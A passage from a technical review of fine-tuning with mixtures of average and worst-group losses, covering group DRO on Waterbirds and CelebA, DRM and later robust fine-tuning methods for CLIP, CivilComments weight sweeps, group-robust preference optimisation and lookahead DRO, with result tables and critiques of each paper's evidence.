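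With C = 2, the value that did best on validation data, the amount added to the training loss is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and about 0.03 for the roughly 3,500 landbirds on land. The small group then counts as the worse of the two until its training loss is 0.23 lower than the large group's. This raised worst-group test accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. At C = 4, the adjustment on Waterbirds was too strong, and the model did worse on the larger groups.

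In a mixed objective, the adjustment acts only through the worst-case term, because adding a constant to the average has no effect on training. A value of C tuned at w = 1 will have less influence at w = 0.2, so it would be sensible to hold C fixed while sweeping w and retune it afterwards.

Finer groups are smaller, which worsens noise and overfitting, but the drop in accuracy can be modest. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related attribute, lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when they trained on those four groups and 37.8% with ERM.

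### Checks before a sweep

Two training runs, one at each end of the range, can show whether a full sweep is worth its cost.

1. Run the mixed code at w = 0 and compare its loss curve with that of plain fine-tuning. If they differ by more than random variation, look first at how the batches are drawn.
2. Train at w = 0 and w = 1 with the same seed and number of epochs. Then compute each group's mean loss over the whole training set with the final parameters, because losses logged during training mix early and late versions of the model. If every group is near zero in both runs, stop earlier, strengthen the weight decay or train fewer layers.
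3. Compare the same two models on held-out data, group by group. The Waterbirds result shows that models with equally perfect training accuracy can still differ here.
4. Repeat the w = 0 run with two or three other seeds. A difference between w = 0 and w = 1 that is no larger than the difference between seeds won't support a choice among the weights in between.
5. Plot the group weights q over time, along with the number of examples from each group in each batch. If q has barely moved by the end of the run, η is too small for the number of steps. If q jumps whenever a rare group appears, η is too large or the batches are too small.
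6. If the two ends do differ, try one small weight, such as 0.1, before filling in the grid. Check that its average training loss is no lower than in the w = 0 run and its worst-group training loss no higher, as exact minimisation requires.

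## Changing the weight when fine-tuning CLIP image classifiers

Sagawa and colleagues compared the two ends of the range, w = 0 and w = 1. Li and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP at several weights in between, using dual risk minimisation (DRM). DRM needs no group labels and only one training domain, because its worst-case term comes from written descriptions of the classes. This makes it easy to apply, but a sweep over w then shows the effect of a proxy for worst-case loss.

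### Core features and the worst case

Core features are those that define a class, such as a cougar's tawny coat and small head. Non-core features are anything else in the picture that tends to go with the class, such as a rocky hillside or the grain in one camera's night images. Li and colleagues assume that the true label depends only on the core features, and in the same way in every domain, while the link between the label and the non-core features can change from one domain to another.

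Given enough varied domains, one of them will show cougars against a background that usually goes with deer. A model that relies on the background will have a high loss there, so the model with the lowest worst-case loss should rely on core features alone. Let p_c(y|x) be the best possible prediction from the core features of image x. The proxy for worst-case risk is the model's cross-entropy against that prediction, averaged over ordinary training images:

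$$R_{\text{core}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[-\sum_y p_c(y\mid x)\,\log \hat p_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

Suppose a photograph of a hillside shows only the hindquarters of a cougar behind a tree. The ordinary label is 100% cougar, and a model can get closer to that label by using the hillside as a clue. If p_c gives cougar only 60%, extra certainty from the hillside raises this loss.

The argument is plausible, but Li and colleagues assume that the training images are fairly diverse, and they don't prove a bound on how far R_core can be from the true worst-case risk.

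### From class descriptions to soft labels

Nobody knows p_c, so Li and colleagues estimate it with GPT-4 and the original CLIP model. They asked GPT-4 for one short sentence on the visual features of each class and told it to leave out the animal's surroundings. For the cougar, GPT-4 wrote "a large, tawny cat with a muscular build and a small head". One sentence was not enough for satellite images, so they used six for each land-use class in FMoW and averaged the encodings. The descriptions for all 1,000 ImageNet classes cost less than 10 US dollars.

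CLIP can then measure how similar an image is to each description. To check that this similarity depends on the object rather than its background, Li and colleagues used 19,097 images from Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 classes with strong background clues. With ordinary captions, removing the background lowered the average similarity by 31%, while removing the object lowered it by only 2%. With the GPT-4 descriptions, removing the background lowered it by 10% and removing the object lowered it by 56%. This is good evidence that the descriptions work as intended for everyday objects, but it is little evidence about satellite images, which CLIP handles poorly.

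Turning similarities directly into probabilities works badly, because every description has some similarity to images that contain none of its features, and the amount varies between classes. Li and colleagues therefore rescale each class by its own training images. Let ξ(x, y) be the exponential of the similarity between image x and the description of class y, divided by CLIP's temperature. Over the training images labelled y, let a_y be the lowest value of ξ(x, y) and b_y the highest. The rescaled value is

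$$\gamma(x,y) = \frac{\xi(x,y) - a_y}{b_y - a_y} .$$

The soft label assigns probability γ to the correct class and divides the rest among the other classes in proportion to their own γ values. For example, if ξ runs from 2 to 12 over the cougar images, a cougar image with ξ = 8 has γ = 0.6. If ocelot has γ = 0.5 for that image, dog has 0.3 and every other class has 0, the remaining 0.4 splits into 0.25 for ocelot and 0.15 for dog.

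Under this rule, the cougar image with the lowest similarity gets γ = 0, so its soft label gives no probability to the correct class, "cougar". An image can also be less similar to the ocelot description than any ocelot image is. Its γ for ocelot is then negative, so an implementation must replace negative values with zero.

Even so, the rescaling is essential, because a bad proxy can do far more harm than a badly chosen weight. Without rescaling, Li and colleagues got an ID score of 32.1 and an OOD score of 24.2 on iWildCam with CLIP ViT-L/14, compared with 56.0 and 41.9 for fine-tuning with no worst-case term.

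### The two losses and the prediction rule

DRM trains both of CLIP's encoders on two losses at once. The average term uses the ordinary captions ("an image of a cougar") and the ordinary labels. The proxy term uses the GPT-4 descriptions and the soft labels. With λ as the penalty weight,

$$\min_\theta\; R_{\text{captions}}(\theta) + \lambda R_{\text{core}}(\theta), \qquad w = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda} .$$

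Li and colleagues derive this form from an upper bound on worst-case risk, using the duality theorem discussed earlier. For the average term, they use CLIP's original image-and-text loss, as Goyal and colleagues do in FLYP ("finetune like you pretrain"), so DRM with λ = 0 is exactly FLYP.

The conversion to w is algebraically correct, but w = 0.5 doesn't mean that the two terms affect training equally. FLYP's loss compares each image with the captions in the same batch, whereas the proxy term compares it with every class in the dataset. The two terms can differ a lot in size and gradient, so a w that works well for DRM may work poorly for a mixture with a group maximum.

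The fine-tuned model can classify an image in two ways, by its similarity to the captions or to the descriptions. DRM mixes the two predictions:

$$\hat p(y\mid x) = \beta\,\hat p_{\text{captions}}(y\mid x) + (1-\beta)\,\hat p_{\text{descriptions}}(y\mid x), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{1+\lambda} .$$

Since β = 1 − w, the same number sets the balance in training and in prediction. At λ = 3, if an image scores 0.9 for cougar from the captions and 0.4 from the descriptions, its final score is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.525.

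### Results compared with FLYP

Li and colleagues tested DRM on five datasets. Besides ImageNet, iWildCam and FMoW, they used Dollar Street-DA and GeoYFCC-DA, where the OOD photographs come from countries outside the training set. Training lasted 10 epochs on ImageNet and 20 on iWildCam and FMoW. They chose λ from 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 by the score on ID validation data, a grid that leaves out 0 (a later section asks whether such data can justify a positive λ). These are the results for CLIP ViT-B/16, with 95% intervals over five runs:

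| Dataset | ID, FLYP | ID, DRM | OOD, FLYP | OOD, DRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.6 ± 0.0 | 82.0 ± 0.3 | 60.2 ± 0.1 | 63.2 ± 0.2 |
| iWildCam | 52.2 ± 0.6 | 54.1 ± 0.5 | 35.6 ± 1.2 | 40.0 ± 0.6 |
| FMoW | 68.6 ± 0.2 | 68.7 ± 0.3 | 41.3 ± 0.8 | 45.9 ± 1.1 |
| Dollar Street-DA | 82.4 ± 0.3 | 81.4 ± 0.2 | 71.8 ± 0.2 | 73.9 ± 0.3 |
| GeoYFCC-DA | 71.0 ± 0.3 | 71.8 ± 0.4 | 58.0 ± 0.3 | 62.5 ± 0.4 |

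The OOD gains range from 2.1 to 4.6 points, well outside the intervals. The ID changes are smaller, and some are gains and others losses. DRM had higher OOD scores on the first three datasets than plain fine-tuning, linear probing, a penalty on parameter movement, and linear probing followed by full fine-tuning. It also had higher OOD scores than four more recent methods on iWildCam and FMoW. Averaging DRM's parameters with those of the zero-shot model, as Wortsman and colleagues proposed, raised OOD scores by up to 1.4 points on the first three datasets.

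On ImageNet, DRM's gain over FLYP comes mostly from three test sets. DRM was 6.4 points higher on ImageNet-R (paintings and other renditions), 5.2 on ImageNet-A and 2.9 on ImageNet-Sketch, but only 0.4 higher on ImageNet-V2 and 0.1 lower on ObjectNet. DRM's 77.8% on ImageNet-R is almost the same as zero-shot CLIP's 77.7%, so its advantage on that test set comes mostly from keeping accuracy that FLYP lost.

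The gain on ImageNet also shrank with stronger models, from 3.0 points with ViT-B/16 to 2.1 with ViT-L/14 and 1.0 with a version of ViT-L/14 that takes larger images. The OOD gains on iWildCam showed no such decline, at 4.4, 7.3 and 6.0 points for the same three models. Training with DRM took only about 20% longer than with FLYP, and computing the soft labels for ImageNet took under 3 minutes.

### The sweep over λ

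Li and colleagues ran the sweep with ViT-L/14 on iWildCam and ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. The last row comes from their ablation study, where they trained on the proxy term alone and predicted from the descriptions alone, as DRM does when w = 1.

| λ | w | iWildCam ID | iWildCam OOD | ImageNet ID | ImageNet OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 56.0 | 41.9 | 82.6 | 60.2 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 59.1 | 47.3 | 81.5 | 62.5 |
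| 2 | 0.67 | 60.0 | 48.1 | 81.8 | 63.1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 61.8 | 49.2 | 82.0 | 63.2 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 60.9 | 48.6 | 81.9 | 63.4 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 60.1 | 48.5 | 81.7 | 63.3 |
| no average term | 1 | 51.7 | 46.3 | – | – |

On both datasets, raising λ from 0 to 1 produced about three quarters of the OOD gain seen at λ = 3. Between λ = 1 and λ = 5, the OOD score varied by only 1.9 points on iWildCam and 0.9 on ImageNet. Li and colleagues conclude that DRM is fairly insensitive to λ.

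That conclusion holds for the values they tried, which cover only w from 0.50 to 0.83. They tried nothing between 0 and 0.5, where the scores change most, so the best weight could be there. At the other end, removing the average term lowered the ID score by 8.4 points and the OOD score by 2.2 points compared with λ = 5, so the proxy doesn't work well alone, even on shifted data.

The λ sweep was reported without intervals, but in the main experiments the ID interval was ± 0.5 for λ = 3 on iWildCam and ± 0.3 for DRM on ImageNet. On iWildCam, λ = 3 probably beats λ = 1. On ImageNet, the ID scores for λ = 1 to 5 are within half a point of each other, so there is little basis for ranking them.

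Li and colleagues describe the ImageNet result as a gain of 3.2 OOD points and a loss of 0.6 ID points, but no row of their sweep matches both numbers. The OOD and ID changes are +3.0 and −0.6 at λ = 3, and +3.2 and −0.7 at λ = 4. The difference is trivial, but it would be more accurate to quote both numbers from the same row.

### Why both scores can rise

On iWildCam, the ID score rose with λ up to 3, even though a larger λ gives the average loss a smaller share of the objective. The reason seems to be that the model overfit less. In the training logs, accuracy on the training images fell from 88.29% to 87.41% between λ = 1 and λ = 3, while accuracy on the ID validation images rose from 81.64% to 82.43%, which narrowed the gap from 6.7 points to 5.0.

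This result fits the earlier proof that raising w cannot lower the average training loss at an exact minimum. The model got slightly worse on the training images but improved on new ones, which the proof doesn't cover. Soft labels are a plausible cause of the improvement, because they don't push the model to be certain about an animal that is mostly hidden.

The logged accuracies start at λ = 1, so they don't explain the first and largest step. They also measure plain accuracy, whereas the iWildCam scores are macro F1, in which rare species count as much as common ones. On ImageNet, the ID score was lower at every positive λ than at λ = 0, perhaps because there was less overfitting to remove with 1.2 million training photographs.

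### What else changes between λ = 0 and λ = 1

At λ = 0 the model uses one set of texts, ordinary labels and one prediction rule. At λ = 1 it trains on a second set of texts with soft labels, and half of each prediction comes from the descriptions. The table can't separate these changes from the weight. The ablation study, also with ViT-L/14 on iWildCam, separates some of them:

| Training | Prediction from | ID | OOD |
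|---|---|---|---|
| FLYP (λ = 0) | captions | 56.0 | 41.9 |
| DRM | captions | 60.4 | 45.1 |
| DRM | descriptions | 54.8 | 47.2 |
| DRM | mixture | 61.8 | 49.2 |
| DRM with ordinary labels in both terms | mixture | 57.3 | 45.1 |
| DRM with soft labels made from captions | mixture | 54.4 | 45.1 |
| Two models, one per term, outputs averaged | mixture | 59.7 | 45.7 |

If the fine-tuned DRM model predicts from the captions alone, as FLYP does, its OOD score is 45.1. So 3.2 of the 7.3 points gained over FLYP come from training, and the other 4.1 appear only when the descriptions also contribute to the prediction. For the ID score, 4.4 points come from training and 1.4 from adding the descriptions.

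The row with ordinary labels in both terms is the most informative control. Its second term is another average loss, computed with different texts, so it does not estimate a worst case. This version still reached an OOD score of 45.1, which is 3.2 points above FLYP. Soft labels raised the OOD score to 49.2 and added 4.5 points to the ID score, but more than two fifths of the OOD gain over FLYP came without them.

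Soft labels made from the ordinary captions did no better OOD than ordinary labels, which supports the claim that the descriptions carry useful information about core features. However, the soft-label run has exactly the same two scores as a run that used captions in both terms and for prediction. This may be a coincidence, but it's a reason not to rely too heavily on the result. Training the two terms in separate models and averaging their outputs scored 3.5 points lower OOD than joint training, so the benefit of joint training doesn't come only from combining two different classifiers.

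The prediction rule also changes further down the sweep. The captions' share of the prediction, β, falls from 0.5 at λ = 1 to 0.17 at λ = 5, so no two rows of the λ table use the same rule. A cleaner sweep would hold β fixed or report the caption and description scores separately at each λ. Neither would require extra training, because β is used only at prediction time.

The choice of average loss also matters more than the choice among positive weights. On this task, DRM's OOD score was 43.9 with plain fine-tuning in place of FLYP, 5.3 points below the FLYP version, and 46.3 with linear probing followed by full fine-tuning. Across weights from λ = 1 to λ = 5, the score varied by 1.9 points.

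### How close the second term comes to a worst case

Li and colleagues never measure worst-case risk. Their proxy for it uses the training images and fixed targets from the original CLIP model. They describe it as a form of self-distillation, which means training a model on its own earlier predictions. The proxy could raise OOD scores by keeping the model close to zero-shot CLIP, whether or not it lowers the highest loss in any domain.

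Most of the scores are averages, so they only partly show how DRM affects the worst case. The exception is FMoW, where the OOD score is the accuracy in the worst region, and DRM raised it from 41.3% to 45.9%. Across the five ImageNet test sets, the lowest score is 48.1% for FLYP (on ImageNet-A) and 52.5% for DRM (on ImageNet-Sketch). Both results suggest that DRM improves the worst case, but they compare λ = 0 with only one chosen λ. There is no sweep of worst-region accuracy, so it's unknown whether a larger weight on the proxy keeps helping the worst region. Li and colleagues could test this with their existing models by computing the loss separately for each camera location and checking whether the highest loss falls as λ rises.

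The proxy also depends on what GPT-4 and CLIP learned in training. On iWildCam with ViT-B/16, descriptions from five language models gave OOD scores between 38.7 and 40.5, all above FLYP's 35.6, so the choice of language model mattered little there. Descriptions from the smallest model, Llama-3 8B, gave a score of 39.2 even though they got the colour of some animals wrong. But Li and colleagues found GPT-4's descriptions inaccurate for eye disease and breast tissue, and they did not check every description they used. In those fields, a developer would need an expert to write or correct the descriptions before a sweep over λ could be very informative.

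### Weight sweeps in later CLIP methods

Two later papers each test a range of values for a weight, λ, on a term that measures change from zero-shot CLIP. That term isn't a worst-case loss, so λ can't be converted to w.

*StarFT* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) starts from FLYP and adds captions with an irrelevant background, such as "a photo of a husky on the beach". For each image, it penalises the model when its probabilities over captions of the *wrong* classes differ from those of zero-shot CLIP. This is meant to stop the model from learning new links between classes and backgrounds during fine-tuning. StarFT's λ falls steadily to zero during training.

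In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) work only on the image encoder. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an encoding as a few active features, here 16 out of 2,048. Their method, SAE-FT, penalises features that are active in the fine-tuned model but weren't for the same image in zero-shot CLIP. It also penalises changes that the autoencoder's features cannot express.

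Both sweeps use ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, and their OOD score is the mean over four test sets, without ObjectNet:

| Method | λ | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarFT | 0.1 | 83.0 | 63.1 |
| | 0.5 | 82.9 | 64.4 |
| | 1.0 | 82.4 | 64.9 |
| SAE-FT | 50 | 83.2 | 64.3 |
| | 70 | 82.9 | 64.6 |
| | 90 | 82.5 | 64.7 |

The two values of λ differ so much because the penalties have different units. In both methods, a larger λ raised OOD accuracy and lowered ID accuracy, and each OOD point gained came with a larger ID loss as λ grew. For StarFT, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 added 1.3 points of OOD accuracy and lost 0.1 points of ID accuracy, while raising it from 0.5 to 1.0 added 0.5 and lost 0.5. Similarly, in the earlier calculation, a small first step away from ERM raised the average loss only slightly, although that calculation used training losses. The SAE-FT scores at λ = 50 and λ = 90 come from single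 runs, so differences of 0.1 points between them are not meaningful.

At λ = 0.1, StarFT's ID accuracy was also 0.4 points above the 82.6% that Kim and colleagues list for FLYP. At λ = 1, its lowest positive setting, DRM's ID accuracy was 1.1 points below FLYP's. The two penalties aren't comparable in size, but these results are another reason to try DRM with λ well under 1.

A fixed weight may not be the best choice either. When Kim and colleagues held λ constant at 0.5 instead of letting it fall, OOD accuracy was 0.2 points higher and ID accuracy 0.6 points lower.

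Controls in both papers suggest that much of the OOD gain on ImageNet comes from staying close to zero-shot CLIP, by almost any method. Kim and colleagues got an OOD mean of 60.6% with FLYP, 63.8% when they added random words to the captions, and 64.2% when they added background descriptions, so random words gave 3.2 of the 3.6 points. Morelli and colleagues tried a plain penalty on the squared change in each image's encoding, which needs no autoencoder, and got 64.5%, against 64.6% with their full method. They call the gain over direct regularisation marginal. Li and colleagues did not run either control, so part of DRM's gain on ImageNet could also come from staying close to zero-shot CLIP.

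### Comparing DRM with the later methods

Neither Kim and colleagues nor Morelli and colleagues include DRM among their baselines, so any comparison has to go across papers. The table uses ViT-B/16 throughout. The ImageNet OOD column for DRM and for the first FLYP row is the mean over the four test sets that all three papers share:

| Method | Source | ImageNet ID | ImageNet OOD | iWildCam OOD | FMoW OOD |
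|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLYP | Li and colleagues | 82.6 | 60.5 | 35.6 | 41.3 |
| FLYP | Kim and colleagues | 82.6 | 60.6 | 36.6 | 40.1 |
| DRM | Li and colleagues | 82.0 | 64.3 | 40.0 | 45.9 |
| StarFT | Kim and colleagues | 82.9 | 64.4 | 37.1 | 41.0 |
| Plain penalty on encodings | Morelli and colleagues | 82.8 | 64.5 | 34.7 | 42.8 |
| SAE-FT | Morelli and colleagues | 82.9 | 64.6 | 38.1 | 42.8 |

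On ImageNet, DRM has no visible advantage over the later methods, which match its OOD accuracy and have an ID accuracy 0.8 to 0.9 points higher. Another method, Suzuki and colleagues' DiVE, makes the encodings of many reference images and captions shift by the same amount, which preserves the distances between them. It reached 82.5% ID and a mean of 63.2% over all five OOD sets, the same mean as DRM. DRM is also missing from the DiVE comparison.

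On iWildCam and FMoW, DRM's reported OOD scores are still the highest in the table, by 1.9 and 3.1 points. Zero-shot CLIP is weak on both datasets, so keeping the fine-tuned model close to it should help less, and the descriptions may add the most here. The plain penalty scored below FLYP on iWildCam, which fits that explanation.

Gaps of this size between papers need caution, because scores for the same baseline can differ by more. CaRot, a method that trains the model to match a running average of itself, has a worst-region accuracy on FMoW of 39.8% in the paper by Li and colleagues and 26.8% in the one by Kim and colleagues. For plain fine-tuning on ImageNet, the four-set OOD mean is 55.3% in one and 59.1% in the other. FLYP's scores agree more closely. On FMoW, DRM gained 4.6 points over the FLYP run in its own paper, and StarFT gained 0.9 over the one in its paper. Differences in set-up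 probably don't explain all of that gap, but confirming this would require running both methods in the same code.

*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports plain accuracy on iWildCam instead of macro F1, so its iWildCam results can't go in the table. Chopra and colleagues start from the three-domain maximum described earlier, but they train with an ordinary task loss plus two weighted penalties, one on sharp changes in loss when the parameters move and one on unstable image encodings. As in DRM, the stated worst case motivates the penalties, but training never computes the maximum.

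Kim and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy directly by fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet and testing it on Waterbirds, without any training on Waterbirds. Zero-shot CLIP had a worst-group accuracy of 25.9% and an average accuracy of 87.1%. FLYP lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.5% but left the average almost unchanged at 87.2%, so an ordinary OOD average would have hidden the drop. StarFT raised worst-group accuracy to 40.2% and the average to 90.1%. They report these results only for their chosen λ of 0.5, so the results show that a penalty of this kind can improve accuracy on a real worst group, but not how the improvement changes with the weight.

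## Changing the weight in text classifiers and language models

The CLIP studies report worst-group accuracy for at most one chosen weight. Chen and colleagues tested 21 weights on CivilComments, a dataset of toxic comments. Most work on larger language models compares average training with worst-group training or varies a setting other than w. There is therefore less direct evidence about w for text than for images.

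### A sweep on online comments

Chen and colleagues trained a linear classifier instead of fine-tuning a language model. A fixed hash function assigns each word of a comment to one of 4,096 slots, which the classifier takes as input. They chose this set-up to compare training objectives without also comparing what each model learns about language. They score each model on its mean accuracy and on its accuracy in the worst of 16 slices. Each slice combines one of eight identities that a comment may mention, such as Muslim or female, with one of the two labels.

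They varied a share ε from 0 to 1 in two objectives:

- **LV-Empirical:** (1 − ε) × average loss + ε × highest single loss
- **LV-Group:** (1 − ε) × worst-group loss + ε × highest single loss

In LV-Empirical, ε is the mixing weight w, and the worst-case term is the single-example maximum. LV-Group has no average term. Its ε moves between two kinds of worst case, so it doesn't convert to w. Both objectives take the maximum within each batch and smooth it slightly, so a comment whose loss is 0.1 below the highest gets 37% as much weight as the comment with the highest loss. Both also leave the comments with the most unusual features out of the training data.

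For each method with a setting to choose, the table shows the one with the best worst-slice accuracy on validation data. The figures are test accuracies in per cent, averaged over 20 runs:

| Method | Group labels in training | Selected setting | Mean | Worst slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | – | 89.1 | 2.2 |
| LV-Empirical | no | w = 0.6 | 89.9 | 18.5 |
| CVaR | no | worst 5% of each batch | 83.5 | 23.0 |
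| Chi-squared DRO | no | half the largest radius | 79.8 | 24.7 |
| Group DRO | yes | – | 77.0 | 45.6 |
| Group DRO, filtered data | yes | – | 76.8 | 45.3 |
| LV-Group | yes | ε = 0.45 | 82.8 | 51.6 |

At ε = 0, LV-Empirical is ERM on the filtered data, which scored close to ERM on all the data. LV-Group at ε = 0 is the filtered version of Group DRO. At ε = 1 the two objectives are identical, because only the highest single loss remains. Chen and colleagues plot the results at ε = 1 but don't give the accuracies. They selected 0.6 and 0.45 by worst-slice accuracy on validation data, so ε = 1 can't have scored higher than either on that measure.

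LV-Empirical had the highest mean accuracy in the table, slightly above ERM's, but it misclassified more than four fifths of its worst slice, even though the hardest comment in each batch had 60% of the weight in its objective. LV-Group, which replaces the average term with a group term, was 33 points more accurate on the worst slice and 7 points less accurate on average.

One likely reason that so much weight on hard comments does so little for the hardest slice is that a slice can have low accuracy even if none of its comments has the highest loss in a batch. Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.3 on every comment in a slice. Its accuracy there is zero, but each comment has a loss of only 1.2. A single comment elsewhere with a probability of 0.02 has a loss of 3.9 and takes nearly all of the worst-case weight in its batch. A group term can detect the slice's high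 mean loss. Wrong labels would add to the problem, and people often disagree about what counts as toxic. Chen and colleagues don't report which comments supplied the maximum, so neither explanation is confirmed.

CVaR and chi-squared DRO spread the weight over more comments and did a little better in the worst slice, but their results there varied by 5 to 6 points between runs, too much to rank one above the other. Neither objective includes an average term, and their mean accuracy was 6 and 10 points below LV-Empirical's. On this task, knowing the groups mattered far more than how the objective weighted hard examples. All three robust methods without group labels scored between 18% and 25% in the worst slice, while every method with group labels scored above 45%.

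LV-Group scored 6 points higher than Group DRO on both the average and the worst slice when both used the same filtered data. The gain on the average seems fragile. When Chen and colleagues replaced the linear classifier with a network with one hidden layer of 256 units, LV-Group still beat Group DRO by 6 points in the worst slice (48.5% against 42.5%), but its mean accuracy was 2.7 points lower than Group DRO's. The trade-off kept its general shape when they doubled the number of word slots or made the maximum ten times sharper.

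These results don't show how a fine-tuned transformer would respond to a change in the weight. A linear classifier on 4,096 word slots can't fit a large set of comments exactly, but a large network may fit its training data so well that the objective stops mattering, as happened with the ResNet-50 on CelebA.

### A weight for preference fine-tuning

The last stage of training a language model often uses human preferences. People compare two responses to a prompt, and training makes the preferred response more likely. If most of the comparisons come from one country or age group, the average loss mostly reflects that group's preferences. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimise the loss of the worst-off group instead. (The initials of group robust preference optimisation are better known for group relative policy optimisation,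 an unrelated reinforcement-learning algorithm.)

Their starting point is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which compares the model in training with a fixed reference model, normally a copy from just before this stage. For a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is

$$\ell = -\log \sigma(b\,h), \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)},$$

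where π is the probability that a model gives to a response, σ is the logistic function and b is a constant that controls how far the model may move from the reference. If training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one, h = log 4 ≈ 1.39. At b = 0.1 the loss is then 0.63, down from 0.69 at the start.

Ramesh and colleagues worry that pure worst-group training may lower average performance, so they also propose a mixture:

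$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g L_g(\theta) + \chi \max_g L_g(\theta).$$

L_g is the mean loss over group g's comparisons, and the μ_g are group weights that the developer fixes in advance. The sum is therefore a weighted average of the group losses, the maximum is the worst group's loss, and χ sets the balance between them. If each μ_g equals the group's share of the data, the sum is the ordinary average loss and χ equals w. The paper also allows equal weights, in which case χ = 0 gives small groups more influence than ERM does.

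For example, suppose China supplies 12% of the comparisons in a dataset and four other countries supply the rest. If China is the worst group and χ = 0.2, its share of the next gradient step is 0.8 × 0.12 + 0.2 ≈ 0.30 when the average weights countries by their share of the data, and 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.36 when it weights them equally. A paper therefore needs to report how it weights the groups in the average as well as the value of χ.

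Ramesh and colleagues define an explicit mixing weight, χ, for language models, but in the May 2024 version of their paper they test no value between 0 and 1. They compare ordinary preference training with pure worst-group training and leave the tuning of χ to future work.

The choice of loss also changes what "worst group" means. When training starts, the model and the reference are the same, so h = 0 for every comparison and every group has the same loss, about 0.69, even if the reference ranks one group's responses correctly 95% of the time and another's only half the time. The group with the highest loss during training is therefore the one whose loss has fallen least since the start, which may not be the group whose responses the model ranks least accurately. A developer who cares about the final accuracy in each group should measure it separately.

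The main experiment used Gemma-2B, a small open language model, and survey questions with answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Each prompt named a country. That country's most popular answer was the preferred response, and another option, drawn at random, was the rejected one. Ramesh and colleagues used identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the loss above with the squared distance between h and a target of 1/(2b). Averaged over five seeds, the worst-group version had lower loss and higher accuracy in the worst country than ordinary IPO, and the losses of the five countries were closer together.

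Training moved weight towards groups 2 and 5. If the numbering follows the paper's list of countries, these are Egypt and Japan, which both have more data than India or China, so the worst group isn't necessarily the smallest. The test sets are small, though, with about 57 examples for Egypt and 71 for Japan, so one example changes Egypt's accuracy by nearly 2 percentage points.

Copying this set-up requires care with the step size for the group weights. At b = 0.01, the value they used, the target is 50 and every group's loss starts at 2,500. Their step size of 5 × 10⁻⁷ multiplies China's weight by about 1.01 for each comparison sampled at the start. They used a step size of 0.01 on synthetic data, where losses start at 25. Here, that step size would give practically all the weight to the country of the first comparison sampled.

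In the synthetic experiments, which used 300 comparisons from two groups, dividing each example's loss by the size of its group worked almost as well as worst-group training when the groups differed only in size. When one group was harder to learn, worst-group training reached a lower worst-group loss than this fixed weighting. However, in some of those runs, the worst-group version of IPO had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary IPO but chose responses with a lower true reward, which Ramesh and colleagues attribute to overfitting. A sweep over χ that recorded only the loss would not show this drop in reward.

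### Earlier attempts to balance tasks

In *Balancing Average and Worst-Case Accuracy in Multitask Learning*, Michel, Ruder and Yogatama (2021) tried to achieve good average and worst-case accuracy without choosing a mixing weight. They trained models from scratch on many tasks at once, so their results don't directly test fine-tuning.

Their complaint about ordinary worst-task training is that it ignores what a training step does to the other tasks. Lookahead DRO, their alternative, predicts each task's loss after one small step and then picks the task weights that make the highest *predicted* loss as low as possible. For task weights v_j and a step of size s, the predicted loss of task i is

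$$\ell_i - s\sum_j v_j\,\nabla\ell_i\cdot\nabla\ell_j .$$

The product of two gradients is positive when training on one task helps the other and negative when it hurts.

Suppose task A has a loss of 1.00 and task B has a loss of 0.95. Each gradient has length 1, their dot product is −0.5, and the step size s is 0.1. Ordinary worst-task training first steps on A alone, which lowers A's loss to 0.90 but raises B's to 1.00. B is now the worst task, so the next step trains on B and raises A's loss again. Lookahead DRO gives A two thirds of the weight and B one third, which brings both losses to 0.95.

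If several choices of weights are equally good, the method takes the most even one. This helps when the worst task has stopped improving. Its gradient is then zero, so no choice of weights changes the highest loss, and the method weights all tasks equally. A mixing weight below 1 protects the other tasks more crudely, by using the average term to keep their weights above zero.

Small errors in the estimated gradients changed the chosen weights a lot, so Michel and colleagues update a running set of weights instead of solving for new ones at each step. They also recompute the gradient products only every 100 or 1,000 steps, because doing so requires a separate gradient for every task.

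After a synthetic test in two dimensions, they used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs that they divided into 20 tasks of five classes each. Lookahead DRO reached about the same worst-task accuracy as ordinary DRO with no loss of average accuracy. But each method's curve shows its best checkpoints on the *test* set across every combination of settings they tried. They tried nine combinations for lookahead DRO, five for ordinary DRO and one for equal task weights, so their own method had more chances to produce a good result. The differences also shrank as the network grew, as one would expect if a larger model can do well on all the tasks at once.

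The language experiment trained a transformer on web text in 39 languages. It used perplexity, the exponential of the mean loss per token, where lower is better. Some languages are harder to predict than others whatever the model does, so the table also shows how far each perplexity is above that of a model trained on that language alone:

| Training | Average perplexity | Worst perplexity | Average excess (%) | Worst excess (%) |
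|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to data | 48.7 | 135.5 | 358 | 1,171 |
| Data size to the power 0.3 | 24.0 | 41.2 | 131 | 214 |
| Equal for all languages | 23.9 | 48.7 | 128 | 198 |
| DRO | 24.5 | 35.1 | 143 | 287 |
| DRO on excess loss | 23.9 | 50.7 | 127 | 169 |
| Lookahead DRO | 23.6 | 55.5 | 126 | 192 |

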